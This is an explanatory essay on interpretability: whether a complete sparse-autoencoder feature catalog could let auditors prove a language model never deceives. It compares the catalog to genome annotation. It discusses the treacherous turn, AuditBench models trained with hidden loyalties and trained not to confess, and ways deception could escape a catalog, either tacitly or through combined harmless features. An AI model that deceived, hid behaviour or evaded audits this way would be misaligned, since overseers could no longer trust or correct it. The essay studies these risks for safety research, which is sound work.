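# Would a complete catalog of a language model's features support safety claims?

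## Features, dictionaries and safety audits

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and its billions of numerical weights come with no explanation of what they do. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes internally. One goal of the field is a feature catalog, which would list and describe the properties a network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this code contains an error". If the catalog were complete, an auditor might be able to use it to say what the model will never do.

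Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had no way to show that a model would never deliberately deceive, but they thought that enumerating all its features would be a promising tool for doing so. Researchers disagree about whether a catalog of features can be complete, and whether a complete one would support such a claim, since a list of parts does not explain how the parts work together. Genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA, faced both problems earlier, which makes it the natural comparison.

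### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Researchers treat the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and in certain layers they call the individual numbers neurons.

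A catalog of neurons would be easy to make, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In a small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues therefore look for features as directions in the model's activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. If one feature is present at strength 3 and another at strength 1, the activation is three times the first direction plus the second. They admit that "feature" is hard to define well and use a provisional definition.

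A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Networks can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, and superposition appeared as they made the features sparser. The evidence for full-sized language models is less direct. Finding neurons that each respond to several features does not prove superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simple case. If two perpendicular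 feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions still do not overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, researchers must find those directions without knowing the features in advance. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The paper's version works as follows, in slightly simplified notation.

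Let x be an activation, a list of D numbers. The SAE has n units, with n larger than D. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength fᵢ for each unit i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of D learned weights, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up", cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The strengths f₁ to fₙ together form the sparse code, in which nearly every entry should be zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

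x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the learned direction that belongs to unit i, b is a learned offset shared by all activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The directions d₁ to dₙ make up the dictionary. Training adjusts every w, c, d and b to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The double bars stand for length. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ is a number that the researchers fix in advance. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a poorer reconstruction. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and stretching all the directions to match, without changing anything else. The unexplained variance is the share of the variation in x that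 x̂ fails to capture.

This loss has no term for human concepts or for what the model later does with the activation. Templeton and colleagues still call the units "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because a match between these units and the model's own features needs to be shown, so a latent is a candidate feature.

### A small example

Take a plane, so D = 2, and three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

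d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues identify this triangle as the best way to fit three equally important, equally sparse features into two dimensions. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the reconstruction where it was. Now let the activation be twice the second direction, x = 2d₂, and set b to zero. Many codes rebuild it perfectly:

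| Code (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| (1, 3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 5λ |
| (5, 7, 5) | 3 | 0 | 17λ |

Every perfect code without negative entries has the form (t, 2 + t, t), and its penalty is (2 + 3t)λ. The reconstruction error cannot tell these codes apart. Only the penalty can, and it favors t = 0. (It also pulls a little too hard. With λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95 rather than 2, an instance of the shrinkage that Shi and colleagues describe and that several newer SAE designs try to remove.)

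The SAE's choice of a single latent is right only if the network was using one feature. If the network had been using all three, at strengths 1, 3 and 1, the activation would have been the same, and the SAE would still have returned a single latent with almost no error. If all three had been equally strong, the activation would have been zero, and no decoder could have distinguished that state from one with no active features. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about the network. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the general point that reading a code as the recovered features requires an extra rule for choosing among the codes consistent with the activation, and that sparsity is the usual rule.

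*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical condition for a sparse code to be unique. It uses the "spark" of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m active latents each. The triangle has a spark of 3, so a code with one active latent is unique, but the condition does not guarantee uniqueness for codes with two. The condition also assumes that the directions are known. A real SAE has to learn them, and many pairs of dictionary and code can yield the same reconstruction.

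### From latents to descriptions

Training produces thousands or millions of numbered but unnamed directions, or latents. To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate it most strongly. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, nearly all the top passages for latent 31,164,353 mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also activates, more weakly, on passages about other bridges, monuments and tourist sights.

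People cannot read passages for millions of latents, so language models write the descriptions. The method dates to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described every neuron of the much older GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 reads text samples marked with a neuron's activations, writes an explanation, and then uses that explanation to simulate how the neuron would behave. The explanation's score measures how closely the simulated activations match the actual ones.

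Practice in late 2026 follows this outline but uses a stricter test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the describing model receives up to ten top passages and five more from each quarter of the latent's active range. The wider sample is useful because *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions written from top passages alone score worse. A different language model then predicts whether the latent fires on a passage, given only the description and the passage. Some of the passages don't activate the latent, and the hardest of these activate another latent with a similar direction.

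The main test of a latent's description is the text on which the latent does not fire. "Mentions a famous landmark" would fit every top passage of the bridge latent but still be wrong, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that activating examples cannot test whether an explanation is specific. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat a description as a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble with the reverse question, whether a latent fires on all the text that fits its description. This would matter a lot to an auditor, because an inactive "deception" latent is reassuring only if it reliably fires when deception is present.

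### Interventions, probes and circuits

Knowing when a latent fires does not show what it does, so researchers change the latent inside the running model and watch the output. Ablation removes the latent, and steering increases it. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased a latent for errors in code, the model answered a correct program with an invented error message. The edits caused these outputs, but Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that this does not establish whether the unedited model relies on the same mechanism.

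Probing requires no dictionary, but the researcher has to think of one concept to look for in advance. They label activations by whether the concept is present and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, which is a weaker result than it sounds. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are readable even in networks with random, untrained weights.

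A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behavior, such as the path from a feature for "this variable name contains a typo" to a predicted error message. Bricken and colleagues saw decomposing a model into features as a first step toward finding circuits, with most of the work still to come. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A claim reaches the lowest level if some trace of the feature can be read from the activation, and the fifth if an intervention through the claimed pathway succeeds. The sixth requires an account that correctly predicts the model's inner states and behavior in new cases.

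### What a safety audit has to answer

A safety audit is an investigation of whether a model has harmful goals or behaviors, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. Auditors of a real model have no known answer to check their findings against, so researchers practice on models they have deliberately trained to have particular behaviors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained half of the models on sample conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, and then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor, also a language model, questions the target, sometimes with an extra tool such as an SAE, and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. The audit succeeds if any of the guesses is right.

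That kind of success shows that a behavior exists, and one good example is enough to show it. The tool that led to the example doesn't have to be reliable, because the auditor can check the lead against what the model actually does, and a false lead only wastes time.

A guarantee that a model never does something is a claim about every input, and there are too many inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens, and a model may misbehave on very few of them. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the search may have been poor. A complete catalog is attractive because it would let auditors check a finite list of parts instead of every possible input. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the computation. But the argument fails if a single relevant part is missing,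 so unexplained variance that would matter little in a search for examples is a serious problem for a guarantee.

The auditor also could not simply look for a deception feature and clear the model if there is none, because a model that knows about the world will represent deception. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for lying and power-seeking, warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A more useful claim would be about circuits, for example that no feature for deceiving takes part in producing the model's answers to users.

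### The genomic comparison

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence built from four chemical letters. The human genome has almost 3.3 billion letters, according to *Non-Coding DNA*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a product, typically a protein. Protein-coding genes make up only about 1 percent of the human genome, according to MedlinePlus' *What is noncoding DNA?*, and the rest is non-coding DNA. Some non-coding DNA consists of regulatory elements, which determine when and where genes turn on and off, often by providing sites where specialized proteins attach. Other non-coding DNA has no known function. An annotation is a note on a stretch of the sequence that records what it is and, if known, what it does.

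A feature catalog resembles the Human Genome Project, an analogy that Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Genomics and interpretability both list the parts of a system that nobody designed piece by piece, and both get the list long before they understand it. "Even for genes themselves, we don't always know what they do," the geneticist Michael Snyder told PBS. Non-coding DNA is even harder to interpret, because no hard rules separate a regulatory stretch from one that does nothing. Biologists have also argued in public, most sharply over the ENCODE project, about what "functional" should mean. Interpretability researchers face the same question whenever a latent has a convincing description but no demonstrated role.

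The letters of a genome are in the molecule before anyone sequences it, but latents are produced by a fitting procedure. A researcher who picks a different dictionary size or λ may get a different list of latents.

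## The case for a complete catalog

The argument for a complete catalog starts from the limits of testing. In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah divided the ways a neural network might fail into known and unknown safety problems. Developers can foresee a known problem or observe it in the model's behavior, so they can test for it and train it away. Nobody has thought to test for the unknown problems. Programmers find many unknown problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah wanted auditors to be able to do the same with networks. He compared a network's weights to the low-level instructions of a complex program and asked for research on translating them into algorithms that people can read.

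There is some evidence that inspecting a network turns up surprises. Researchers who examined CLIP, a model that links images with text, found neurons for topics including religion, pregnancy, mental health and parental status. A neuron for LGBT topics raised the probability of the phrase "I feel accepted". Bias research had mostly focused on a few categories, such as race and gender, so a tester might never have looked for these neurons. But the CLIP findings show only that an inspection can find an unexpected problem, and a guarantee would require knowing that the inspection missed nothing.

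### What testing leaves open

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives "a model will never lie" as the kind of claim that safety calls for. Machine learning normally deals in averages over some population of inputs, and a claim with "never" in it is about the worst case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain the difference in terms of logic. One working exploit proves that a program has an exploit. The claim that it has none is about every possible attack, and no finite list of passed tests settles it. Only a proof does. (A language model's possible prompts are strictly finite in number, but far too many to run.)

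Random testing gives only a weak bound on how often a model lies. Suppose a tester draws a million prompts at random from a model's ordinary traffic and catches no lies. With zero failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which here is three in a million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts a day could still lie 3,000 times daily. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the same traffic.

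Deception would make behavioral tests even less reliable. Olah's 2021 text mentions the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it understands the setup, then pursues other goals once it knows it is no longer in training. Such a model would pass the same tests as an honest one, so more tests of that kind would not help distinguish them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens behavioral tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

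### The argument in five premises

In "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues hope for a "universal quantifier" over features, meaning a way to make claims about every feature in a model. They call it a significant step toward showing that certain types of circuits do not exist. They also expect it to help with "unknown unknowns", because an auditor who goes through every feature would not have to guess in advance what to look for. Olah repeated the idea in 2023 and called it "vague, highly speculative".

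Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. Every behavior of concern runs through features.
2. The catalog lists all the features.
3. The catalog describes each feature correctly.
4. Auditors can tell how the features combine.
5. All of this holds on inputs unlike the ones that researchers studied.

If all five were true, auditors could show that no combination of features produces deliberate deception, and conclude that the model will not deceive anyone on any input.

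Proponents are least specific about the first premise, that features produce all of a network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues write that enumerating the features would cover a network's behavior "in a sense", and Olah uses nearly the same qualification. The qualification matters because if a behavior could arise without any feature producing it, auditors could read a perfect catalog and never find it. The toy networks cannot show whether the premise holds in general, because the researchers put the features into the data themselves. Templeton and colleagues were fairly persuaded that the theory of features and superposition is useful in practice, but added that it "still isn't that tested". The researcher Lewis Smith later made this premise the main focus of his criticism.

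A complete catalog is hardest to achieve for rare features, which are also where completeness matters most. The rarer features are, the more of them a network can pack into superposition, and the less often they appear in the data researchers would use to find them. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people as little known as several of the paper's own authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. A secret phrase that triggers a harmful behavior could be rarer still. A catalog could therefore cover nearly everything the model does in ordinary use and still lack the entry an auditor needs.

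Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get a full list of a model's features. Developers could train models without superposition, so that features would line up with neurons and be easy to list. Researchers could recover the features from a finished model, which sparse autoencoders later attempted. Or developers could reduce superposition during training so that researchers would have less to decode. In the toy networks, a simple penalty on activations removes superposition but makes the networks perform somewhat worse. Elhage and colleagues expected all three approaches to be very difficult for a competitive language model. They were somewhat hopeful because superposition appears and disappears abruptly in the toy networks, which suggests that training could eliminate it entirely.

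Correct descriptions matter because auditors would reason from the labels. In an example from Olah's 2021 text, an auditor checking a model for bias finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, and would probably conclude that the model is biased. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the conclusion is much less clear. Features are supposed to give auditors clear labels like those in the first case, but a wrong label would do more damage than an unreadable one, because the auditor would have no reason to look again. For example, an auditor might trust the label "discussion of lying" on a latent that also fires when the model is about to lie. Templeton and colleagues raise a related concern that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of this, but they also had no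 rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's computations faithfully.

### From features to combinations

A capable model will represent deception in any case, so the claim Elhage and colleagues give in a footnote is that "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". To support it, auditors would have to know how the features connect as well as what they are. Thirty million features, roughly the number Anthropic found in one model, form about 450 trillion pairs. If auditors had to check combinations one at a time, they could not finish, even with a complete catalog.

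Olah argues that features are useful because people can reason about them independently. In 2021 he sketched how this might work, in what he calls a "proof by induction". Researchers start with a theory of what each neuron or feature in the first layer responds to. They then take those theories as given, show that the weights leading to the second layer compute what their theories of that layer predict, and repeat the step until they reach the output. Each step involves only one layer's weights, however many inputs there are. Since the weights are the same for every input, an exact proof would also cover inputs that nobody had tried. Olah added that this process could verify certain types of safety claims.

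The closest thing to a worked method for enumeration had one small success in 2021, when Olah judged that researchers had roughly achieved enumeration for the circuits that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Those circuits have about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. Approximation also matters more in a deep network than in a shallow one, because errors can accumulate across layers. If the theory for each of 50 layers held on 99 percent of inputs, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would hold on only about 60 percent.

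Elhage and colleagues state the fifth premise explicitly. In their toy networks, features that occur together tend to lie at right angles to one another, so superposition seems to vanish on a narrow enough range of inputs. Researchers might therefore try to explain a model one kind of text at a time. Elhage and colleagues reject this shortcut because safety claims need explanations that hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it. A catalog built with an SAE has a similar weakness. Researchers train the SAE and label its latents on a sample of text, so the catalog brings back the sampling problem it was meant to avoid.

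Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on activations from text, yet latents also fired on matching images. A latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on vulnerable code and on abstract discussion of the subject. These observations, which they called very preliminary, suggest that known features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs. An auditor would also have to rule out additional features that appear only on such inputs, and evidence about known features does little to rule them out.

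### Too many features to read

Even if a method found every feature, people could not read millions or billions of entries, let alone the connections between them. Olah's main hope is that the features are organized, since a large database is understandable because its entries follow a scheme. The features of image models often come in families that vary along one dimension, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation. Earlier work on language models had found neurons that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would make a family with two variables. Researchers had used such regularities to simplify some early circuits in image models by as much as a factor of 50.

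The weights might show how features group into families. Olah describes experiments on image networks with separate branches, in which similar neurons collected in the same branch. A smaller experiment suggested that neurons in networks without branches group themselves in a similar way. The pattern in the branched networks broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition, but Olah expects such structure to reappear once researchers can undo superposition. In a hypothetical success from his 2021 text, researchers find that 0.1 percent of a model does all its social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would show up there. An auditor could then ignore the rest of the model, provided someone had shown that no other part can do social reasoning.

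Different models may also share features. In its 2023 announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic reported that the features it found were largely universal between different models. If that held for large models, researchers could carry their descriptions from one model to the next and review only the differences. Olah proposed such a comparison in 2021, likening it to how programmers review changes to code. It would save a great deal of work, but the features that differ might be the dangerous ones. Olah also asked for studies of features that appear only in especially large or sophisticated models.

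The last answer is to have AI read the catalog. Olah thought automation might be necessary and said he would accept it if so, but he preferred methods people can carry out themselves. An auditor who relies on one AI system to check another has to ask whether the first is trustworthy. He thought there were probably ways around this, but many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which is when an independent check is most useful.

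### The claim as the method scaled

Researchers sounded most confident in 2023, when SAEs first produced readable features from small language models. Anthropic said the next primary obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped for "enumerative safety", which they defined as explaining a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. They called this "an ambitious dream" and reported that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in the activations.

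Others sometimes described the idea more crudely. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a survey of policy and technology, describes enumerative safety as establishing that a model is safe because all its component features are safe and desirable for the task. That definition would rule out almost any useful model, since a model has to recognize nerve agents to refuse to discuss them. It would also count a model as safe even if its harmless features combine to do harm. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated the first difficulty in their footnote on circuits.

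When Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they hoped that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They suggested that future work might support claims such as that keeping certain features off, or on, provides high assurance that Claude will not help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. But they did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, and they did not know how they would recognize a full set or whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. They estimated that finding every feature with existing methods would take much more computing than training the model had.

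They also named obstacles that a larger dictionary would not remove. A model may spread a feature over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer cannot fully capture such a feature. The components that move information between tokens may have their own superposition problem. They wrote that some of these difficulties were fundamental and required new research, eight months after the announcement that the main obstacle was engineering.

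### Recent defenses of full understanding

In his 2025 essay, Amodei makes an urgent plea for interpretability, but his goal is more modest than Elhage and colleagues' guarantee. He reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If researchers knew all the concepts and circuits, he would use that knowledge for a checkup, comparable to an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". Such a tool would be very valuable and could be built from an incomplete catalog, but it would not show that a model never deceives.

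In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team who is speaking for himself, defends the larger goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He gives two reasons. First, a model's behavior often fits more than one explanation, for instance when the model may be scheming. Gao compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

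Gao also proposes ways to measure progress, which earlier statements of the hope mostly lacked. In one demanding test of a catalog's descriptions, researchers replace the model's real activations with those the descriptions predict, then check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, the descriptions have captured what the model needs, at least on the text they used. To test an explanation of a circuit, researchers disrupt everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model still shows the behavior. On the strongest versions of such tests, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao sees this as room for improvement, though it also shows how far the field was from a verified catalog at the end of 2025.

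Gao's best evidence of progress is that smaller circuits can now explain a model's behavior. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with 64 channels in each. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to have sparse connections, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing model. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, and suggests that the field could reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

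One commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Gao's side might answer that a person only needs to look up the part relevant to a given question. The commenter responds that even one perfectly reliable answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, so the whole model must be examined. Elhage and colleagues wanted to enumerate every feature for much the same reason.

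The commenter once hoped that good arguments short of proof would be enough, but lost some of that optimism because networks often compensate when researchers remove a part. Gao grants that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. The two may not disagree much about which research to fund. The commenter wants most of the projects Gao favors to continue, and objects mainly to organizing them around a goal that is probably out of reach.

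## The case that a catalog would leave out what matters

Even a complete catalog, with every entry read by auditors, might omit part of what the model does. Lewis Smith worked on sparse autoencoders on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, but he was giving his own views in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The essay argues that networks may do some of their computation without features. This challenges the first of the argument's five premises, that every behavior of concern works through features.

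### Two claims about directions

Researchers often say that networks represent features as directions. Smith distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features this way from the strong claim that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak claim, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but the strong claim is much more speculative. An SAE can only return directions, so its successes are poor evidence about anything a network might store in another form.

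Much SAE research adds the assumption that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Smith calls this assumption monosemanticity. The strong feature hypothesis combines it with the strong claim.

A large enough catalog would fully describe a model if and only if the model stores everything as directions and every direction has a readable meaning. If networks store some things in other ways, researchers could list every direction and still miss part of the computation. If some directions have no readable meaning, the list could cover the whole computation, but auditors could not judge every entry. Smith treats the two assumptions as logically independent, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

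He is unsure how many researchers would defend the whole hypothesis. He compares it to the assumption that people act rationally, which economists often use despite knowing it is false. But he thinks the plan to enumerate a model's features and check whether each is safe depends on the hypothesis. One argument that language models contain far more features than SAEs have found also depends on it. Models can recite facts for which nobody has found a latent, but this suggests that the dictionaries are too small only if a model needs a separate direction for every fact it knows.

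### Entries that explain too little

Smith gives a loop counter as an example of a variable that a catalog would describe badly. Many programs repeat a step a fixed number of times and keep a count to stop at the right point. The count has a simple, exact role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a person can't understand it without understanding the program.

Suppose a language model kept such a count while processing a single token, and an SAE assigned a latent to it. The passages that activate the latent most strongly might have nothing in common, because the latent tracks the stage of a calculation. Automated scoring would then rate the latent poorly.

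Smith does not report a counter of this kind in a real model. He believes researchers have seen latents for "nth item in a list", but an item's position in a list is a property of the text. He argues that ruling out such variables would require the very strong claim that language models are limited to shallow computations.

A readable latent can also mislead if its meaning depends on where the network uses it. Smith looked at how small models from the Pythia family handle relative clauses. In a sentence such as "The keys that the guard carries are heavy", the model has to track that "keys" is plural. Several latents seemed to do this, but when he looked at the passages that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many of them seemed to stand for something narrower. A description based on those passages would miss what the latent does in the relative clause. Smith, adapting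 an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, says that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network.

Even a correct label can describe how a network stores a conclusion without explaining how the network reached it. A feature labeled "Arabic" might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. Both versions would fire on ordinary Arabic text, but they might differ on Persian, which uses a modified form of the same alphabet, or on Arabic typed in Latin letters. An auditor with only the label could not predict how the feature would respond in those cases.

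### Features that are not single directions

A network might also store a perfectly readable property in a form that one direction cannot capture. Suppose it represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, with the days numbered from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday. Day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Placing the days on a circle makes calculation convenient. To find the day three days after Saturday, the network rotates the point three sevenths of the way around the circle and reaches Tuesday. A single number would not work as well, because the values along any axis rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. On the horizontal axis, for example, Monday and Saturday both have the value 0.62. GPT-2 and some larger language models do arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle.

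An SAE could represent this plane with seven latents, one for each day. Each would have a clear description, and together they would reconstruct every point exactly. But the list would not show that the days form a circle or that the model calculates by rotation. The time of day would be even harder to catalog, because it varies continuously and the number of latents would depend on the size of the dictionary.

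A reader of Smith's essay suggested when to expect each form. If a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, the boundary between the two outcomes defines a single direction, perpendicular to it. If the network only has to combine properties, each property can occupy a space of several dimensions. Smith also mentions a suggestion from the researcher Martin Wattenberg that features may instead form tight clusters of activations. An SAE might then give extra latents to the most common clusters simply because that reduces its error.

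To fix these problems, a catalog would need entries for circles and clusters as well as directions. Olah has proposed a definition of linear representation that goes beyond single directions, and Smith thinks most of his own arguments would still hold under it. Smith worries most about things that would have no entry of any kind.

### Explicit and tacit representation

A system can act on something without having any internal state that represents it. Smith takes this idea from *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett from the early 1980s. Dennett argued against the assumption that a system that models something must contain an identifiable item representing it.

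As Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, the essay distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. An explicit representation is a physical item that a system stores and can interpret and use, such as a cell in a spreadsheet. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

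Dennett describes tacit representation less fully, using the example of a pocket calculator. When a calculator works out 2 + 2, it explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but none of the rules of arithmetic. Engineers designed the circuitry so that its behavior conforms to those rules. Spitzer concludes that a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system a disposition but that the system does not use as a representation. A calculator that looked up its answers in a stored table would represent the same sums explicitly, and a user might not be able to tell the two machines apart.

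A latent that stands for a property of the text would be an explicit representation. Some dispute whether tacit representation is representation at all. Spitzer argues that it is, because a calculator's circuitry carries information about how to add and has the function of doing so. Smith thinks it matters little whether we call it representation. An auditor mainly needs to know whether a behavior can occur without an internal state that stands for it.

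Any system that uses explicit representations must also have some tacit knowledge, because representations alone cannot produce behavior. Suppose a chess player finds legal moves by consulting an internal picture of the board. The player still has to find a legal move on that picture, which is almost the original problem. A stored rule about how knights move does not help by itself, since something has to read the rule and apply it. At some point, a mechanism must produce the right result without consulting another representation. This argument does not show that anything as complex as a goal can be tacit.

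Smith's example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over a much weaker move B. Sometimes the reason is a property of the position that researchers can read from the network. In other cases, the program chooses A because the positions following it were better on average across a very deep search. Some variable presumably records the decision, but not the reasons for it. Those reasons are spread across the whole search, and there may be no single state that contains them.

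Smith uses AlphaZero as a clear proof that tacit computation exists, though he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search like AlphaZero's inside a language model's weights. Models that reason in writing come somewhat closer to AlphaZero, because they can explore and compare options over thousands of tokens. A catalog of what each activation represents would contain only fragments of that process, although the written text might reveal more of it.

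In his other case, many animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes and those of their relatives. They do this through many separate behaviors, and the goal need not appear anywhere inside them. Smith accepts that one could refuse to say that a bacterium represents this goal, but the bacterium still pursues it well.

Spitzer discusses a smaller example that researchers have worked out in detail. A female cricket's tracheal tube transmits the frequency of her species' song especially well, and each burst of a male's song makes her turn and move toward it. She reaches him without a map or any explicit representation of his location, even though the task seems to require recognizing his song, working out where he is and planning a route.

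### No deception feature, therefore no deception?

An auditor cannot prove that a model is unable to deceive by showing that no deception feature takes part in producing its answers. Even if the auditor's catalog is complete and accurate, the model could still deceive people in two ways.

A model could deceive a user through a combination of features that each have a harmless description. For example, one feature could represent whether a claim is true, and another whether the model affirms or denies the claim to the user. The model contradicts its own knowledge when it affirms a claim it represents as false or denies one it represents as true.

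No direction in the plane of K and S separates the honest cases from the dishonest ones. For any weighted sum aK + bS, the values for the two honest cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to zero, and so do the values for the two dishonest cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A threshold below both dishonest values would have to be negative, and a threshold above both honest values would have to be positive, so no single threshold can separate them.

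A model could compute the mismatch and store it along a third direction, but it does not have to. If the model repeats the user's opinion, its answer will contradict the information it has stored whenever the user is wrong. The auditor would find entries for the user's opinion and for agreement, and neither would look like deception.

Deception could also be tacit, with nothing in the model representing it. In a story of Dennett's, a rival programmer complained that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully predicted how the program played, although nothing in the program represented that aim. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen.

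A chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move among them. This order looks like a safeguard against moving the queen too soon, but it can fail if the programmer designed the scoring of moves for later stages of the game and rewarded aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program would reach the queen much earlier than the programmer intended.

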